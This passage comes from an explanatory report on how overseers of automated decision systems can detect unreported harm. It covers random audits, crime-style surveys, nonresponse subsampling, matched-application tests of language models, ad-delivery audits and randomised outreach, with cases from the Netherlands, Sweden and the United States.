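Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels for each system under review, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle reuse a grader's accuracy measured on other systems, provided the grader behaves the same way on the new system. The correction also works better when the human-labelled files contain an unusual mix of good and bad decisions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007 under such shifts, while the paper's own calibration method was off by up to 0.14. But it also found the correction much less precise when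 the grader was weak. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) partly remedies this with a way of choosing the human-labelled cases that shortens the confidence interval.

An overseer who uses confirmed complaints as a ready supply of known errors could overestimate the grader's sensitivity, since errors that people noticed may also be easier for software to spot.

### Tax returns, food benefits and hospital records

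Governments and hospitals have used random review for decades. Some programmes look for mistakes by the public rather than the authority, but the arithmetic is the same.

The US Internal Revenue Service runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due. The National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, weighted to represent all filers, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the agency also uses the random audits to train the models that select returns for operational audits. Without the random audits, the models would learn only from the kinds of return that auditors already suspected.

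The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps Americans on low incomes buy food, and publishes its payment error rate every year. USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, against a threshold of 6% set by Congress. The rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so some of what the department calls waste is money that families should have received and did not.

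A payment error rate also misses families that a state wrongly refused, because there was no payment to check. The programme samples refusals separately, which matters because a state penalised only for payment errors has a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. Prendergast's officials, who feared only complaints, had a reason to approve such applicants.

Hospitals offer the closest comparison between random review and voluntary reports. Reviewers using the "trigger tool" method scan a patient's record for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion, then judge whether the care caused harm. The Estonian study cites a 2016 review that concluded that 30–35% of general hospital admissions involve such harm, and that voluntary reports find about 4% as many cases as the trigger method. Another review, *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health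 Records*, estimates that voluntary reporting captures 2–8% of cases. The staff expected to file these reports are trained and know the reporting system, so they face fewer obstacles than a rejected job applicant.

Regular sampling can be small. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records a month. Over four years this came to 960 records, enough to estimate a rate of 30% to within three percentage points. Reports are still useful because, as *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes, one method may miss events that another finds.

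### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a simple risk profile to look for students who claimed the larger grant while living at home. The profile scored students on type of education, age and distance to their parents' address, and staff then chose whom to visit. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, report that the profile scored more than 350,000 students and that its unequal effects went unnoticed for over ten years.

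DUO had also drawn random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit, reports misuse among 3.6% and 3.8% of these students. The risk-based checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. But the random samples gave no consistent support for using age or type of education in the profile. Only certain distances from the parents' home were clearly linked to misuse.

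The samples were too small to show whether misuse differed by origin. About 22% of grant recipients in 2014 had a non-European migration background, so a sample of 387 would include roughly 85 of them and, at the average rate, three cases of misuse among them. To detect a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%, DUO would have needed about 750 students from each group.

The first sign of bias came from people who had contested their penalties. Lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented had a migration background. The consultancy PwC then used migration figures for whole postcode areas and could not reach a firm conclusion. Algorithm Audit had rejected that method because students who live away from home may differ from their neighbours.

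Statistics Netherlands worked out the origin of more than 300,000 grant recipients and released totals for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports these totals, which have no sampling error because they cover everyone who received the grant on the chosen dates. The profile had labelled students with a non-European background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. After staff chose whom to check, these students were 6.2 times as likely to be checked, and three times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. The staff's choices thus widened the disparity more than the algorithm did. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and suggests that working instructions, such as one that exempted student houses from visits, may have contributed.

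The cases DUO caught could not show who misused the grant most. In 2014, 86% of the students it found in breach had a non-European background. About 60% of visits to students with this background led to a finding of misuse, compared with 17% of visits to other students. Students with a non-European background may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against them. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, a university news report, describes some of the evidence as extremely weak and says DUO lost a quarter of the court cases. A larger random sample, with the same standard of proof for everyone, could have separated the two explanations.

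Appeals did not reveal the problem either, because DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. An overseer who compared overturn rates would have concluded that the system was fair.

The government has since decided to reverse every penalty from 2012 to June 2023 and pay compensation. The education ministry set out the terms in a letter of April 2026 (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). The ministry will offer €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 students who were penalised, and €500 to about 12,000 who only had a visit. The total cost is about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration. These students do not have to claim, because DUO knows who they are. But up to 4,000 people visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 must come forward themselves, because DUO has no good records of them.

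### Benefit checks in Sweden

A random sample exposed a disparity in Sweden. From 2013 the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were picked at random.

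In the random cases, women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select a woman. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to face an investigation.

The other comparisons are less clear. The model selected people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as others, and wrongly flagged them 2.4 times as often. But when it selected them, it was right 1.2 times as often as for people with a Swedish background. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, which random sampling cannot determine. Lighthouse Reports considers it unfair because these groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the mistakes in the random sample.

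Random sampling also cannot correct a bad definition of what is being counted. The agency used random cases to estimate fraud, and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. It then labelled every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had checked whether the parents meant to cheat. This rule classified nearly a quarter of the applications with errors as fraud, whereas a four-day rule would have classified just over 6% of them that way.

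The agency's supervisory body had analysed the same 2017 data and concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. It later designed its own fairness test, which was so lenient that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed the first stage. Journalists obtained the data from the supervisory body and published their analysis in November 2024. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model while the data protection authority was investigating it, and that the authority closed the case in November 2025. About seven years passed between the first analysis and the end of the model's use. An overseer can reduce the risk of such a delay by deciding and publishing in advance what result would lead it to suspend a system.

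### Dividing a budget

With a budget of 2,000 reviews, the hypothetical agency could examine every complaint and still read enough random files to compare the two groups.

| Files reviewed | Errors found | Harm rate, group A | Harm rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 380 complaints only | 380 | 0.6–100% | 0.2–100% |
| 2,000 random files | 120 | 2.8–5.2% | 6.3–9.7% |
| The 380 complaints and 1,620 random files without one | 470 | 2.8–5.2% | 6.2–9.8% |

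The third option finds about four times as many errors as the second and estimates the harm rates almost as precisely. The choice is easy because the agency receives few complaints and all of them are valid. If it received 4,000, mostly unfounded, reviewing them would use up the whole budget. The overseer could then reserve 1,100 reviews for the random sample needed to detect a gap between 4% and 8%, and spend the other 900 on complaints. The law may not let her ignore the remaining complaints, in which case the random sample needs its own budget.

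She can also make the random sample more productive. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* studies how to select tax returns so that the audits both recover unpaid tax and yield a sound estimate for all taxpayers. The basic principle is to give every file some chance of selection, give suspicious files a higher chance, and weight each result by the inverse of its file's chance.

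In an earlier example, the agency had 40,000 complicated files with a 12% harm rate and 60,000 simple ones with a 2% rate. An equal-chance sample of 2,000 finds about 120 errors. If the overseer draws 1,600 complicated files and 400 simple ones, she finds about 200 (192 + 8). She can still estimate total harm correctly by multiplying each group's harm rate by its number of files (40,000 × 12% + 60,000 × 2% = 6,000), and in this case the estimate is exactly as precise as the one from the equal-chance sample. Dropping the simple files altogether would miss a fifth of the harm.

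### Cost, intrusion and missing group data

If each review takes an hour, 2,000 reviews are a year's work for slightly more than one full-time employee. A company that makes 100,000 decisions a year can probably afford this. Colorado, however, assumed its attorney general would need only 0.4 of a full-time post, so regulators would mostly have to require companies to do the sampling, and would check a small part of it themselves.

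Intrusion is a more serious objection when a review involves contact with the public. Critics of random tax audits say the audits burden people who have paid what they owe, and about 96% of the Dutch students in the random samples had done nothing wrong. Reviewing a lender's or insurer's files is much less intrusive, because the people concerned usually do not have to do anything.

The Dutch have also found a less intrusive check for cases that do require contact. DUO has selected students at random since June 2023 and sends a letter before any home visit. In a trial, it asked randomly chosen students to send written proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract. A large share did so, and Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) says such requests will become a permanent first check, with more intrusive methods only for cases they do not resolve.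 DUO eventually wants to return to risk-based selection but lacks enough clean data from past checks to validate a new model. Random checks can supply that data if DUO selects enough students.

Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group, but many organisations do not record ethnicity or religion. EU data protection law restricts the collection of such data, though the AI Act allows some use of it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One way around this, used in the Dutch case, is for a statistics office to match the files to its own records and return only group totals, so the agency never learns any individual's origin. This works best for public bodies with good identifiers, and even in the Netherlands the matching was not finished until May 2024, two months after DUO published its first findings.

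Holstege and colleagues tested a method that needs no such data. Their software repeatedly splits the files into clusters to find those the algorithm treats most differently, then uses a separate part of the data to test whether the differences could be due to chance. In DUO's files, the cluster with the highest share of high-risk labels contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15–18 or 25–50. These characteristics matched those of the groups national statistics had shown to be worst affected.

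However, the profile's three criteria were education, distance and age, so the software had largely reproduced DUO's own rules. Someone still had to know that students with a non-European background were more likely to fit that description. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, who must decide whether a cluster corresponds to a protected group and whether there is a good reason for the difference in treatment.

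## Surveys, test applications and outreach

A random review of files can find only harm that shows in them. It misses people who never saw an offer or gave up before applying, and people whose files look correct but aren't, such as a loan applicant whose record includes a stranger's debts. It also misses later harm, as when a chat user follows bad advice about a medicine and falls ill.

An overseer can look for people who were harmed but never complained by asking the public what happened to them or inviting those affected to come forward. She can also test the system with invented applicants.

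### Crime surveys as a model

Police records have the same gap as complaint counts, because they mostly contain crimes that somebody reported. The US government fills this gap with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which in a typical year covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. Interviewers ask people what happened to them in the past six months, whether the police found out and, if not, why. The household surveys that exposed unreported underpayment work in a similar way.

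Police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). These are still the latest figures, because *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) estimates how much crime there was but not how much of it people reported. Figures for individual types of crime are less reliable. The reported share of robberies rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, when only half the usual sample answered the questionnaire behind these figures.

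The other half answered a redesigned questionnaire, so comparing the two versions shows how much the questions matter. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the new version picked up more crime, and that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report. The table compares the two versions for 2024, using figures from the two government reports.

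| Crime | Share reported to police | Change in estimated number with the new questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 73% | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | −3% |
| Simple assault | 40% | +30% |
| Theft (except vehicles) | 25% | +31% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 24% | +62% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | +42% |

Vehicle theft does not fit the pattern, and the estimates for the rarer crimes are imprecise. Still, a badly worded survey could miss much of the harm that complaints miss.

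### Asking everyone a system has handled

A company or agency that uses an automated system can randomly sample its decisions, including approvals, and contact the people affected once the consequences have had time to appear. It should ask them about facts. A lender could send people the debts it has on record for them and ask whether they are correct. A benefits agency could ask people whether they have since fallen behind on rent, and a chat provider could ask users a week later whether they followed the chatbot's medical advice and what happened next.

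People can answer survey questions about events such as falling behind on rent without knowing that software was involved, blaming anyone or finding the right office. The survey therefore avoids most of the steps at which potential complainants drop out. Reviewers still have to check the answers, since someone can fall behind on rent after a correct decision. They should also compare answers between groups to find disparities that individual respondents cannot see.

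The survey also helps to estimate the filing rate. In a sample of 1,000 people from group B at the hypothetical agency, about 80 would have suffered harm, but only one or two of them would have complained, which is too few to give a useful rate. The agency can instead use the sample to estimate that about 4,000 people in the whole group were harmed, then divide the group's 80 valid complaints by that number to get a filing rate of 2%.

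People who never applied are not on the agency's list. Researchers can reach them by sampling addresses, as the crime survey does, and asking people who qualify for the benefit whether they considered applying and what stopped them. This is expensive if few people qualify. If one household in 50 qualifies, finding 1,000 such households means contacting 50,000.

### People who do not answer

People who ignore official letters may ignore both the complaint form and the survey. Even the crime survey has this problem. Truman and Tapp report that 53% of eligible households took part in 2025, as did 78% of eligible people within those households, so the survey reached roughly 41% of the people it was meant to cover.

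A low response rate does not always ruin a survey. NORC's *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a study of people who did not answer a large US poll, explains that the damage depends on two things:

error = share who do not answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who do not)

Suppose the agency writes to 2,000 people in group B and 800 reply. If 5% of those who reply suffered harm, compared with 10% of the others, the agency would report a harm rate of 5% when the true rate is 8%. The error is 0.6 × (5% − 10%), or −3 percentage points. Writing to 20,000 people would reduce random error, but this error would remain if the same pattern held.

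The agency could chase all 1,200 who did not reply, but visits and repeated phone calls are expensive. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a cheaper solution in 1946, which is to pursue only a random subsample and give it extra weight. If the agency visits 300 of the 1,200 and persuades them all to answer, it finds about 30 harmed people. Each of the 300 stands for four people, so the estimate is

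(40 + 4 × 30) ÷ 2,000 = 8%

The 40 are the harmed people among the original 800 respondents. The drawback is a wider 95% interval, about 6% to 10%, compared with 7% to 9% if all 2,000 had answered.

National statistics offices use this method. NORC describes an earlier version of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which sent questionnaires by post, telephoned people who did not return them, and then followed up only a subsample of those who still had not responded. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

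Staff need to choose the subsample at random, because if they keep calling until they have enough answers, they will mostly get the people who are easiest to reach. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* warns that small businesses in such surveys in effect "opt in", so it is debatable whether those who answer are still a random sample.

Some people will not answer even a visitor. If only 200 of the 300 answer, and 20 of them suffered harm, the 100 who refuse represent 400 of the original 2,000. The harm rate could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those 400 suffered harm, to 26%, if all of them did. The agency can narrow this range because it has everyone's file. If reviewers find twice as many errors in the files of people who refused, the survey answers probably understate the harm.

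### Sampling without a list

Outsiders often cannot get a list of the people they want to survey. A union that wants to know whether a delivery app underpays its couriers has no access to the app's records. It can still use respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997. Researchers interview a few couriers and give each a small number of coupons to pass on to others. They interview whoever brings in a coupon, give those couriers coupons too, and continue for several rounds.

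Couriers who know many others are more likely to receive a coupon, so each person's answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of couriers she knows. Suppose 100 of the people interviewed know 20 colleagues each and 5% of them are underpaid, while another 100 know only five each and 20% are underpaid. The simple average is 12.5%. The weights add up to 5 for the first group (100 ÷ 20) and 20 for the second (100 ÷ 5), which gives

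(5 × 5% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 25 = 17%

This works only if people pass on coupons more or less at random and the whole workforce is connected. In practice, coupons tend to circulate among friends who speak the same language, so the result is usually much less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. Couriers who know no other couriers will never receive a coupon, and they are also among the least likely to complain.

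### Matched applications

A rejected applicant usually cannot tell a survey interviewer whether her name hurt her chances. Researchers can find out whether names matter by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name and comparing the results.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with invented job candidates. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model decided whether to give each candidate a telephone interview.

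Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the White candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The usual test for such pairs is

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the model had no preference, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

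None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. An overseer should therefore repeat the test whenever the model changes, and look for bias in both directions.

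The result can also depend on which decision the researchers test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. This does not contradict the other study, partly because the two used mostly different models and partly because a hiring tool could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less.

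The main comparison did not isolate gender, though, because the male and female versions also used different descriptions, such as "technical" and "understanding". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

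Both studies tested language models with the researchers' own instructions, whereas an employer's product may add other instructions, hiring criteria and a human check. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) used the older method of sending randomly generated résumés to real job advertisements across the United States. This method tests the whole hiring process, but it does not show whether software or a recruiter caused a difference, and it takes up the time of employers who never agreed to take part.

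The applicants in these tests are invented, so the tests do not identify anyone who deserves a remedy. An overseer also cannot count victims by multiplying the gap in outcomes between paired applicants by the number of real applicants, because real applicants differ in ways that the pairs hold constant. A tool may harm them through one of those differences, such as a career break or a postcode.

The organisation that runs the tool can look for real victims more directly by taking a random sample of actual applications, changing only the name and running them again. If a rejected application now succeeds, the applicant may have missed an interview because of her name. The organisation should also try other names from the same group, because any small change can reverse a borderline decision.

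### Who sees an advertisement

Testers can also use pairs to study advertisements. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, introduced a system to reduce racial and gender skew in who sees housing advertisements. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by running the same advertisement with and without it (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025).

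The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records. Each audience for the race tests had 30,000 people, split equally between Black and White people and between men and women. They ran 36 pairs of advertisements, spending $20 on each advertisement over 24 hours. They measured skew as the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible audience. If men should make up 50% of the audience but make up 40%, the skew is 10%.

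Racial skew was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the correction and below 10% in all of them with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's effect, because the researchers could not see Meta's target and estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements. The raw figures for one advertisement, for a hair product, do not depend on that estimate.

| How the researchers ran the advertisement | Share of views by Black users |
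|---|---|
| Without the correction | 60–65% |
| Labelled as housing | 43–44% |
| Labelled as a job or credit offer | 55–60% |

The correction had much less effect under the labels where the settlement did not require it. It also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less, so skew can fall without anyone gaining access to an offer.

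Even a skew of zero can be misleading, because Meta's measure counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced.

An advertiser can check its own campaigns more simply. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency's 2024 campaigns consistently reached more users whom Google had labelled male than female. Separate campaigns for men and women would have missed users without a gender label, whom Google does not let advertisers target directly. These users are more likely to be poor, because people with little online activity are harder to label. The researchers designed a budget split that included them, which reduced the skew and cost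 less than targeting only labelled men and women, though more than ignoring gender.

These studies cannot identify a woman who would have started a business if she had seen the advertisement. Researchers could survey people in the state to find out whether they had heard of the programme. If an agency already knows who is eligible, though, writing to all of them may do more good than working out who missed the advertisement.

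### Randomised outreach

Writing to people can also reveal why they don't complain. Suppose the agency picks 5,000 people at random from group B and sends them a letter explaining that software made their decision, what mistakes the software can make, and how to request a review. It picks another 5,000 for comparison and sends them nothing. At a harm rate of 8%, each set contains about 400 harmed people.

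| | Not contacted | Contacted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed | 400 | 400 |
| Filing rate | 2% | 12% |
| Valid complaints | 8 | 48 |
| Harmed people who still do not file | 392 | 352 |

The letter went to people chosen at random, so it probably caused the 40 additional complaints. Because the numbers are small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 to 55. So about a tenth of harmed people in group B would complain if told how, and their earlier silence did not mean they were satisfied. Writing to the whole group would bring in about 480 valid complaints instead of 80.

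The experiment does not explain why the other 352 people did not complain. Some may not have read the letter, while others may distrust the agency or still not realise that its decision was wrong. Without a random review, the agency would not know that there are 352 of them, because complaints alone cannot show how many people were harmed.

The agency also needs to test the information and the easier procedure separately to tell which one people responded to. One randomly chosen group could get only an explanation, another an explanation and a partly completed form, and a third both plus the telephone number of an independent adviser. Reviewers should judge the complaints without knowing who got which letter, since outreach may attract weak cases too. In fairness, the agency should write to the people it left out before their deadline to appeal.

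### What field experiments have found

The closest evidence comes from property taxes in the United States, where homeowners can challenge bills they think are too high. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, found in a field experiment and a related natural experiment that both the expected savings and the difficulty of filing strongly affect whether households file a challenge. Richer households may find filing easier because they understand the process better or can hire an agent. A research plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments, predicts, but does not show, that information could narrow the gap between rich and poor.

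Experiments with health insurance suggest that simplifying a procedure can work better than reminding people about it. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes one involving people eligible for premium-free insurance. A letter offering a simpler way to enrol raised enrolment by 6.1 percentage points, from 27.3%, while ordinary reminders had no measurable effect. Among people who would have to pay a premium, the simplified procedure did no better than a personalised reminder.

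Wording can matter too. *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Informed Letters on Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment*, another trial, found larger effects from letters that urged people to act, particularly in states that had expanded Medicaid. In those states, the letters raised enrolment by 1.6 points among Black people and 1.5 points among Hispanic people. These gains are small, and the estimate for Hispanic people is barely distinguishable from zero. Myerson, Espeseth and Dague ran a randomised trial of outreach to people who had to renew their Medicaid coverage, and concluded that administrative obstacles cause eligible people, including some with chronic illnesses, to lose coverage.

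Enrolling in insurance is different from accusing an agency of a mistake, so these results may not carry over to complaints. *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, describes a large trial that did count appeals. The US Social Security Administration wrote to about 44,000 people whose claims for disability benefits it had refused, and compared them with 44,000 others. The letters had no detectable effect on appeals at the first two stages, but they were about help with finding work, so a letter about appealing might still increase appeals. The trial also shows that an agency can run such an experiment on a large scale using its own records.

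### Choosing a method

The right method depends on why the overseer has heard nothing.

| Reason for the silence | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| The file looks correct, but the person knows what happened | Survey of a random sample of everyone the system handled |
| The person knows about the harm but finds it hard to complain | Randomised outreach with a simpler form |
| The person fears the organisation | Confidential survey run by an independent body |
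| The person cannot tell that a trait counted against her | Matched applications, then rerunning real files |
| The person never saw the offer | Paired advertisements and figures on who saw them |
| The person gave up before applying | Survey of eligible people, or letters inviting them to apply |
| Nobody outside the company has a list of those affected | Sampling through social networks |
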